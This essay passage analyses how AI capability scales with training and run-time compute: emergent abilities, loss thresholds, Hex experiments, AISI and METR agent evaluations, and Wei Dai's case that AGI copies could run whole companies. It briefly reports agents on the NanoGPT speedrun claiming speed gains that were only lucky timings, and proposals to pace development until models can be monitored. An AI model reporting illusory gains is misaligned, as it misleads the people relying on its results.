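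This arithmetic is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". Jason Wei and colleagues used the term in 2022 for skills that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that no one could predict by extending the smaller models' results. GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly do simple arithmetic until their training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump only at about 10^23 operations, roughly five times as much compute, so the skill had no single compute threshold.

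In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, raising a model's accuracy on each digit from 50% to 90% raises its share of correct answers from 3% to 59%. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jump became a fairly steady improvement. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

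This explanation is convincing, but the jumps still matter, because a sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong. People cared about GPT-3 because it could do new things. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, one participant quoted an older complaint that GPT-3's impact had "nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity" on a standard collection of text. (Perplexity is another way to express loss, equal to *e* raised to the power of the loss.)

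Later work found that better scoring doesn't remove every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tests, models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a certain level, even with gradual scoring. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. If that is generally true, the threshold depends on loss rather than size, and a developer with better data or methods can cross it with a smaller model.

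Whether a model learns a skill may also depend partly on luck. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models many times on the same tasks, changing only the random numbers used in training. On some tasks, most runs either succeeded or failed, with few in between. Making the models larger changed the odds of success gradually, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump. If frontier models behave similarly, the largest one could fail to learn a skill that a smaller rival happens to learn.

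Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, extend Schaeffer's argument into a formula. If an answer needs *T* tokens and every one must be right, then

chance of success = e^(−T × avoidable loss)

Since avoidable loss falls with compute, we can also use this formula to calculate how much a slightly larger model gains. With an exponent of 0.155, using 10% more compute raises the success rate by at most about half a percentage point, however long the task is. Using ten times as much raises it by at most 13 points. The curve looks abrupt only on a chart that covers many multiples of compute, and two competitors with similar amounts of compute always have similar success rates.

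The formula applies only if errors in every skill shrink as slowly as the average loss, but some could shrink faster. Arithmetic, for example, makes up a tiny share of most text, so a model could learn it quickly while its average loss hardly changed. A small lead in compute would bring a large lead in ability only if a similar jump occurred in an important skill, within the narrow range of compute that separates the competitors. All-or-nothing tasks don't produce such a jump by themselves.

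### How accuracy affects the length of a task

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to long tasks. Suppose a model makes a mistake on each step with probability ε. The number of steps *n* that it completes half the time satisfies

(1 − ε)^n = 0.5

Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε)

When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so

n ≈ 0.69 / ε

Halving the error rate per step doubles the length of the task a model can complete. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% lengthens the task from about 69 steps to about 138, even though the gain looks minor on a test of single steps. The "illusion" in the title is the belief that such small gains in accuracy have little value.

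Returns to compute still diminish unless the error rate falls faster than compute rises. If the error rate is inversely proportional to compute to the power *a*, the length of the task is proportional to compute to the same power. The table assumes that errors fall as slowly as avoidable loss, with an exponent of 0.155.

| Mistakes per step | Steps completed half the time | Training compute needed |
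|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 1 |
| 1% | 69 | 32,000 times as much |
| 0.1% | 693 | 91 billion times as much |

Real models have improved far more quickly. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), the research group METR estimates that the length of tasks AI agents complete half the time now doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long experts need to do it. Doubling at that rate is a tenfold increase each year, the same as the estimated growth in effective compute, so the exponent looks more like 1 than 0.155.

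While training compute grew fivefold a year, training methods also improved, and developers let their models use more compute on each task. Comparing task length with training compute alone ignores those changes and would give an exponent of 1.4, which would make returns seem to be increasing. Fitting Grosch's law to computers of different ages involves the same error. Even with an exponent of 1, a developer with 10% more compute has a model that can handle tasks about 10% longer.

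Mistakes in real work don't follow the simple formula exactly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested models that were given the plan and all the facts they needed, so the only difficulty was carrying out the steps. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models that could see their own earlier mistakes became more likely to make new ones. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. An agent that can find and repair its mistakes may also complete a much longer task than its error rate suggests. Both effects can create large differences between models, but they depend on how developers train and use the models as well as on size.

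### Will small developers catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that diminishing returns will eventually erase most of a large developer's advantage. They compare a leading developer, whose spending on each training run grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. For both, cheaper hardware and better methods together multiply the effective compute a dollar buys by 3.9 each year. The table gives the avoidable loss of each developer's model as a percentage of its starting value, which is the same for both because the leader also starts by spending $1,000.

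| Year | Leader's spending compared with the small developer's | Small developer | Leader | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 80.9% | 66.4% | 14.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 45 times | 53.0% | 29.3% | 23.7 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 94,000 times | 14.9% | 2.5% | 12.4 | 5.9 |
| 15 | 195 million times | 4.2% | 0.2% | 4.0 | 19 |

The leader pulls ahead at first, but then it has little avoidable loss left to remove, while the small developer keeps improving. If *s* is the annual growth that both developers share and *g* is the growth in the leader's spending, the difference is largest after

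years = ln( ln(s × g) / ln(s) ) / (a × ln(g))

With these numbers, the peak comes after about 3.3 years. With the smaller exponent from 2020, it comes after nine or ten.

A small difference in loss can still be easy to notice. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. By their formula, the observer would need about 13 tokens in year 3 and 79 in year 15. The advantage shrinks over that period, but a paragraph is still enough to detect it. The advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

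The leader's lead in time can grow even as the difference in loss shrinks. In this model, the small developer reaches the leader's year-5 performance almost five years later, and its year-10 performance more than nine years later. If the leader passed an important threshold in year 10, it would have years to use the new ability before the small developer had it. A competitor whose spending grew as fast as the leader's would be a much greater obstacle.

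Gundlach and colleagues looked for convergence in real models and found the evidence inconclusive. When they compared models by their number of weights, a rough substitute for training compute, the performance gap between larger and smaller models seemed constant or growing. They also doubt that their argument applies to models that learn from their own attempts at a task, because such models can go beyond imitating human text.

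Fogelson and colleagues, a group that includes the same three researchers, argue that the answer depends on what people value. They give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Success can't exceed 100%, so this engineer has less reason to pay for the best model as models improve. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the AI can finish reliably. Tasks can always get longer, so the leader's advantage never disappears for this engineer.

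The two engineers could be using the same models. If one model makes a mistake on 1% of tasks and another on 0.1%, their accuracy differs by less than a percentage point, but the better model makes a tenth as many mistakes and has one more "nine" of reliability (99.9% instead of 99%). Similarly, in the last two columns of the table above, the difference in avoidable loss falls from 23.7 points to 4 between years 3 and 15, while the ratio rises from 1.8 to 19.

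Fogelson and colleagues prove that any measure with a maximum must eventually converge in this way. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a measure without a maximum converges only if it grows more slowly than log(log *C*), where *C* is compute. This function grows so slowly that raising compute from 10^25 to 10^50 operations increases it by only 0.3, using base-10 logarithms. A developer whose spending keeps growing exponentially faster than its rivals' therefore stays ahead on almost any measure without a maximum.

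Even so, greater reliability is unlikely to make a developer suddenly dominant. By the 0.155 formula, one extra nine requires 2.8 million times as much compute. The leader in the table would need almost 12 years to get one nine ahead of the small developer. If one developer always has 10% more compute than another, it will always make 1.5% fewer mistakes, and its lead will stay the same whether we measure it as a percentage or in nines.

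Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge an exception for contests, such as bids for a government contract, where the smallest advantage may win everything, though luck in the evaluation may help the weaker model. By contrast, some abilities, such as reliably guiding a novice through making a dangerous substance, do most of their harm at a fixed level. Once shared progress brings that level within reach of a small budget, the leader is no longer the only one with the ability. Fogelson and colleagues assume that better methods spread to everyone. A leader that keeps its methods secret would delay its competitors, but they would still catch up eventually on measures with a maximum, as long as some progress was shared.

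### Loss as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes using loss to set limits on AI development. He argues that most AI methods draw on an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, an enormous amount of text. Tests of particular skills quickly become too easy, but loss has remained useful for years. He suggests that developers agree on a level of loss and not go below it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

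Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed collection of the company's internal code. KIberblick gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models with a loss below 0.8 brought large advances in mathematics and computer security. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematics problems began to appear one after another in a company chat. Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know which ones.

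This is the best evidence in the exchange for thresholds that nobody can predict. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's response that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The episode is weaker evidence that the thresholds are sharp, because OpenAI moved from one model to another rather than lowering the loss a little at a time, so even a gradual improvement would have reached its mathematicians all at once. OpenAI was also not entirely alone, since Genewein and colleagues cite candidate refutations of the same conjecture in theoretical computer science by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI.

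Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 scaling law had the exponent of about 0.05, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He replied to Pachocki in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" and publishes Anthropic's figures, but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss measures a model after pretraining, so it leaves out the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well.

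The gap between loss and ability can be large. In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, the Chinese technology writer 极客慢生活 (2026) reports these figures for OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit on loss alone could therefore have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would encourage developers to rely on reinforcement learning even more.

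Low loss doesn't guarantee accuracy even without reinforcement learning. Suppose a model gives the right answer a 51% chance on every two-option question. Its more likely answer is always correct, but its loss is 0.67. Another model gives the right answer a 99% chance on four-fifths of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Its loss is only 0.33, but its more likely answer is wrong a fifth of the time. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that choosing the model with lower perplexity doesn't always select the more accurate one.

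Comparing developers by loss is also difficult because they use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. A fall from 0.80 to 0.75 would remove half the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.70, but only an eighth if it is 0.40.

A company could therefore gain a large lead in ability without a larger pretraining run or a lower loss. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its capability index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. But OpenAI did not keep this advantage for long. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the score of OpenAI's o1 on that index about three months after o1's full release.

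Ord doubts that reinforcement learning can keep providing such gains, because a model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single score, whereas in pretraining it gets feedback on every token. He estimates that this sparser feedback reduces the information a model can learn in an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, and he expects developers to return to some extent to larger pretraining runs.

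OpenAI's figures suggest that pretraining is advancing quickly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Ord worries that this is partly a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase calls that unlikely, but possible because the collection of test code is small and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens.

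Larger training runs may not be the main cause of new skills. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each used less than 10^26 operations of training compute, and often far less. These included models that advanced the frontier. The largest training runs of 2024 used at least as much compute, so better methods must account for much of the progress. The developer with the most compute therefore may not reach the next threshold first.

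The faster loss falls, the less time a given lead in loss corresponds to. If a rival's loss is 0.01 higher than OpenAI's on the same text and falls at the same rate, the rival is about five and a half months behind at the old pace but only 23 days behind at the new one. If a decisive new skill appears at a loss of 0.69, and the rival is equally good at reinforcement learning, OpenAI would have the skill 23 days before the rival.

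## More computing at run time, from board games to open mathematics problems

Anyone who runs a trained model can choose how much compute it uses on each task. With more of this run-time compute, a model can reason for longer, check its work or start again. Two rivals with equally good models could therefore get different results if one uses ten times as much compute on every task.

### Games of Hex

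Board games are good for measuring the value of compute because two systems can play each other directly. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 programs to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The programs worked like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, a search used those suggestions to look ahead, and the program learned only by playing against itself.

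Jones had the programs play about 700 million games against one another and rated them in Elo points, as chess players do. A player who is *d* points ahead of an opponent wins with

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points. Doubling it therefore added 150 points, enough to win about 70% of games. A program with only 10% more training compute than its opponent would win about 53%.

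In those games, every program searched 64 positions before each move. Jones also varied the search from 1 position to 512, and found that a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in run-time compute. At that rate, a program that searches twice as many positions as an equally trained opponent wins about 68% of games. Jones had expected run-time compute to be worth much less than training compute, and suggested that it can replace training so well because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

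Whether it is better to spend more on training or on search depends on how many games the owner will play. Suppose training costs $1,000 and search costs $1 a game. Spending $10,000 on training instead would cut the search needed for the same strength to about 7 cents a game, and the extra $9,000 would pay for itself after about 9,600 games. A company with many customers therefore has more reason to spend on training than one with few.

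Jones looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a program had discovered some key idea, and found none. Strength rose smoothly until play was perfect, after which more compute made no difference. On the 9 × 9 board, a single graphics card could train a perfect player in under three hours. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between compute and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, so the pattern is not unique to Hex.

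### The lottery model

Jones noticed that a very simple game gives almost the same result, and credits the observation to Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. Since every number is equally likely to be the highest, a player with *n* units beats a player with *m* units with

chance = n / (n + m)

A Hex program with twice its opponent's compute wins two games in three. Jones suggested that each program might have a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, with the better strategy winning, but thought the fit between this explanation and the win rate could also be a coincidence.

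A lottery has constant returns to scale, because two small players together hold as many tickets as one player twice the size. But if the players play many games and the prize goes to whoever wins the most, a player with a modest advantage in each game is almost certain to win the prize.

| Games in the match | Chance of winning with twice the compute | Chance of winning with 10% more |
|---|---|---|
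| 1 | 67% | 52% |
| 11 | 88% | 56% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 68% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 93% |

With 10% more compute, it takes a match of about 4,200 games to be 99.9% sure of winning.

The table is right only if the games are independent and neither side changes its tactics. If the smaller player has a 5% chance of finding an opening the larger one can't answer, and would then use it in every game, the larger player's chance of winning the match can't exceed about 95%, however long the match is. War fits the table poorly because it may have only a few decisive battles, and whoever loses the first has less to fight the second with. Hacking also fits poorly, because a hacker can make thousands of attempts on a network but needs only one to succeed, and the defender may fix the flaw afterwards.

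Automated trading and advertising auctions are more like a long game match, because the same programs compete thousands of times a day in similar conditions. But each round has its own prize. A trading program that wins 52% of its rounds will almost certainly finish the year ahead, but with only 52% of the winnings. A small advantage wins everything only when a long series of rounds decides a single prize, which is rare outside games.

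### Trying again until something works

A language model can enter a lottery of its own by attempting the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then over *n* attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it within 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance within 3,000.

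Someone must then pick out the correct answer from the 999 or so wrong ones. This is easy when the answer is a computer program that can be tested or a proof that software can check. A medical diagnosis or a business plan may have no such check, and picking one of the 1,000 answers at random succeeds 0.1% of the time, the same as a single attempt. Taking the most common answer works if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one, but in that case a few hundred attempts are usually enough to show which answer is most common, and further attempts add nothing.

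Experiments follow this pattern. In a note on measuring AI agents, METR quotes a 2024 study by Bradley Brown and colleagues, who found that the share of problems a model solved at least once kept rising as they increased the number of attempts 10,000-fold. Without an automatic way to check answers, the usual methods of choosing one stopped improving after several hundred attempts. METR also reports that AlphaCode, a program that enters programming competitions, solved almost nothing at the first attempt, over 15% of problems with 1,000 retries, and over 30% with a million. The second 15 percentage points therefore took about a thousand times as many attempts as the first.

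With repeated attempts, a slightly larger budget helps very little. By the formula, making 10% more attempts raises the chance of success by at most about 3.5 percentage points. Two companies making 1,000 attempts each will also together solve as many problems as one company making 2,000.

### How scores rise with the budget

Letting a model work for longer is more flexible than starting again, because the model can build on what it has already tried. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, ten times each on every task in five difficult tests. A model could submit any number of answers within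 its token budget. In half the runs, it received feedback on whether each answer was right.

The table compares the largest budget in the study with the budget that other testers usually allow. The last column shows each gain on a common scale because the budget increases ranged from less than double to more than 600-fold.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in score (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
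|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks typed as commands) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

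TerminalBench scores seem to rise little only because the benchmark's usual budget is already close to the maximum. All six models were still improving when they ran out of tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models. Even on FrontierMath, a 10% larger budget would add only about half a percentage point.

Checking answers mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where models that found out whether each answer was right gained 25.2 points from resubmitting, while the others gained 9.3. The second figure is a generous estimate because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or only the last answer lowered scores on most of the tests.

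AISI found that success on hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of a skilled person's work to 14. The tasks became 7 times as long with 20 times the tokens, a scaling exponent of 0.65, so a 10% larger budget would lengthen them by about 6%.

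Another of AISI's results gives conflicting evidence on whether using more tokens brings increasing or diminishing returns. For each of 289 tasks in hacking and software engineering, its researchers took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, by any model. The number of tokens rose as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. At 0.7, returns would be increasing, because doubling the tokens would reach tasks 2.7 times as long. But AISI also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for one that takes an hour. That is about 1,000 times the tokens for 60 times the length, which implies strongly diminishing returns. The data also mix the best runs of many models, so they can't show what any one model would gain from a larger token budget.

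### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one large effort with several small ones, which is a better test of increasing returns. They divided a fixed budget of tokens among ten separate runs and counted a success if any of the ten was right.

On small budgets, one long run did better than ten short runs with the same total number of tokens, because the short runs often ended before making useful progress. The long run stayed ahead until the total reached 9 or 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, and at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. This is a case of increasing returns, with a threshold at roughly the length of run that the problem needs. Above that threshold, ten short runs did better on average. The success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% with one long run to 61% with ten short ones, though someone has to pick the right answer from the ten.

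The most recent models made better use of a single long run. At the largest budget on FrontierMath, three of the six still did better with one run than with ten. If this continues, the range of budgets with increasing returns will grow.

But these runs cost little. If a million tokens cost $5, a 10-million-token run costs $50. *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, which would cost $150 at the same price. Any company that trains its own models can easily pay that, so reaching the threshold doesn't set one apart from its competitors.

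### AI agents and human researchers on the same budget

Run-time compute would matter most if a company could use it to improve its own AI. METR (2026) tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time on eight GPUs from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR gave six AI agents the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days trying to beat it.

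METR summarises each result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR interviewed two leading contributors and used an AI model to estimate the work behind other records. It concluded that a human needs about 16 hours to make training 1% faster, which costs about $2,500 in wages.

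GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. Both seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their programs, so they had only picked out lucky timings. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, while at METR's rate a human would manage about 4% for $10,000. The competition's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain.

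Running an agent ten times doesn't give a company ten times the gain, even if the agent is better value than a human for the first $1,000. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply, leaving none for a second agent of the same kind. To get more apples, the company needs an agent that can reach higher.

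The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement by a human costs $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Most of the agents' spending went on experiments that METR thinks were inefficient, although it doubts that better management would have raised the final speeds. METR notes that an expenditure horizon exists only while agents run out of ideas sooner than humans do. If agents become better value than humans at every budget, a company could turn money directly into research, and a larger budget would matter much more.

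### What an older model can't do at any price

GPT-5's failure on the speedrun suggests a threshold. More generally, METR says that new models may achieve some results that would have been almost impossible for an earlier model, no matter how much was spent. If so, a rival with an older model could not make up the difference by spending more at run time.

McFadyen and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They separated the progress between generations of models into three parts: solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more reliably, and using fewer tokens. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six tests in this analysis. Reliability improved on five of the six, and the number of tokens per solution fell on only four.

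This does not show that the older models could never have solved those tasks. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per run would almost never succeed twice in ten runs, so it would count as unable to do the task, even though it would probably succeed at least once in 3,000 runs.

In practice, though, the price can rise so fast that the difference hardly matters. Suppose each attempt at the earlier 100-step task costs $1, and any mistake ruins the attempt.

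| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of attempts per success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.9 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 95% | 169 | $169 |
| 99% | 2.7 | $2.70 |

A developer whose model gets 95% of steps right can finish the task by spending $169, while one whose model gets 80% right can't realistically spend enough to finish it. So the threshold claim holds for models that differ widely in accuracy.

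When two models are close together, however, the weaker one needs only slightly more computing at run time to match the stronger. Under the scaling law for loss, a developer with 10% more training compute makes about 1.5% fewer mistakes. If its rival gets 95% of steps right, the larger developer gets 95.075% right and, by the same arithmetic, needs 156 attempts instead of 169. The rival can match it by using 8% more computing at run time. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

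### Plateaus and rising costs

A developer that can't get a better model may still try to get more from the one it has by spending more to run it. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines how far this can go, using a METR chart of the length of task each model could complete at different costs. At first the length rises faster than the cost, so returns are increasing. They begin to diminish at what Ord calls the sweet spot, where the model costs least per hour of human work it replaces. Eventually the curve flattens, and Ord marks the point where spending 10% more lengthens the task by only 1%.

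Hourly costs at the sweet spots ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Beyond the sweet spot, hourly costs rose steeply. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Its total cost per task rose from about $10 to $240 for a task 2.7 times as long, so task length grew as cost to the power of about 0.3. On 90-minute tasks, its limit, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

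Ord also found that models capable of longer tasks tended to cost more per hour. He concluded that some of the progress on METR's chart comes from spending that can't keep growing, and that practical use will fall further behind the best results. He calls the evidence moderate. It covers only a few models, and the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that may be several times too high.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related essay by Ord, argues that high costs don't last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025, but only 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, the cost of a task would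 fall from $50,000 when a model can first do it to $500 two years later. Epoch AI cautions that very small models may never be good general agents, and that progress on published tests may exaggerate the fall in cost.

A higher price is also less worrying if the model does more work. If an agent charges $10 for a one-hour task and $80 for an eight-hour task, its price has risen no faster than a human's would. Costs become a limit only if the price per hour of human work keeps rising. Ord found higher hourly prices for the more capable models, so this point doesn't fully answer his concern, but the relation was weak at the sweet spots.

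High initial costs favour the richest developer, since it can afford a new ability first. If costs fall 5 to 10 times a year, a rival that can pay a tenth as much has to wait 12 to 17 months for the same result. A rival that can pay 10% less has to wait 17 to 24 days. Both estimates assume the rival can use the cheaper methods too.

### The unit distance problem

An open mathematics problem is an extreme case, because one success is enough and experts can check it. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, and a rescaled grid does slightly better. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than the rescaled grid. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at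 least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems. After mathematicians had checked the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of run-time compute, and published a curve of the results. This is unusually direct evidence of what more compute can achieve on open research problems. But OpenAI chose the problem because a model had already solved it, so the curve can't show how much compute other open problems would need, or whether any amount would be enough.

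Suppose two companies with equally good models are searching for the same proof, and one makes 10% more attempts each day. If every attempt has the same small chance of success, the larger company finds the proof first 52% of the time, as in the lottery. OpenAI published its proof, so its competitors could read it immediately. If a company kept a valuable discovery secret, its competitors would have to find it themselves. A rival making 1,000 attempts a day, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would need about a day on average to find it.

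## Teams of AI copies and companies run by one AI

A developer can also use run-time compute to run many copies of one model that work together. Each copy needs hardware, so a developer with 10% more chips can run only about 10% more copies. It gains more than that from its size only if each copy gets more done in a large team than in a small one. In human organisations, each person often gets less done as the organisation grows. The computer engineer Wei Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that AI could remove most of this problem. A company or country run by copies of one AGI could then, in his view, keep growing long after a human organisation would have stalled, and could outcompete the rest.

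### Why companies stop growing

Large companies have an advantage because they spread fixed costs over more sales. A monopoly that merges with its monopoly supplier can also stop paying the supplier's markup. Suppose one company is the only supplier of a program, another is the only maker of the machine that runs it, and neither product costs anything to make. At a price of P dollars, 100 − P customers buy the machine. If each company sets the price that earns it the most, the supplier charges the maker $50 per copy, the maker charges customers $75 per machine, and they sell 25 machines for a combined profit of $1,875. A merged company would charge $50, sell 50 machines and earn $2,500.

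According to Dai, companies don't keep merging until only one is left because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. A manager hides bad news to protect a promotion, a department exaggerates its needs to get a bigger budget, and the company pays supervisors and auditors to catch them. A simple formula shows how such costs limit a company's size:

cost per worker = wage + F / n + k × n

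Here *F* is the company's fixed cost each year, *n* is the number of workers, and *k* is the yearly cost of coordinating one worker with one colleague. Growth spreads *F* more thinly but gives every worker more colleagues to coordinate with. The cost per worker is lowest when

n = √(F / k)

The table uses invented amounts, a fixed cost of $100 million and a wage of $100,000.

| Coordination cost *k* | Cheapest number of workers | Cost per worker |
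|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| $0.20 | 22,400 | $108,900 |
| $0.01 | 100,000 | $102,000 |
| $0 | no limit | just over $100,000 |

If the workers were replaced with copies of one AGI that all try to do what the chief executive wants, they would have no careers to protect, so they could ask one another for honest information. Dai expects this to eliminate almost all the costs that come from conflicting aims, which would move the company towards the bottom row. Considering efficiency alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy. Some governments might notice this, nationalise everything and put one AGI in charge.

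The last column shows the company's costs falling by up to a sixth. This saving is an economy of scale rather than a gain in capability, but it might be enough for the company to take over an industry eventually.

Copies with identical code can still have opposed interests, as when each wants a high score for itself. Dai's argument works only if the copies want the same outcome regardless of which one gets the credit, and it assumes that developers will know how to build such copies.

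### What else copies can share

Genewein and colleagues list further advantages of digital workers, all of which grow with compute. A developer can copy an AI's memory as well as its program, so a company with one expert AI tax adviser can have 10,000 the next day and pause them when the tax season ends. Copies can read several books in seconds, so they can give each other the complete record of a project, where people would give a summary. They can also pool what they learn, even by averaging the adjustments that training makes to their weights. If 10,000 copies each work for an hour, together they gain about as much experience as a person does in five years of full-time work, and all of it can be shared with every copy.

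Pooling experience has limits. Genewein and colleagues warn that a record of someone else's decisions may not contain enough information to learn how to make good ones. A rival with 9,000 copies also still collects 90% as much experience as a system with 10,000. The paper considers both vast collectives of similar AIs that constantly share knowledge and a market of very different specialists that compete with one another, and it doesn't assume that identical copies will win.

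A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that Bostrom had made much of the same case in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom also argued that an AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe, so its methods might spread to rivals more slowly. This could make a lead last longer, although a thief who copied the AI's weights would get the whole workforce at once.

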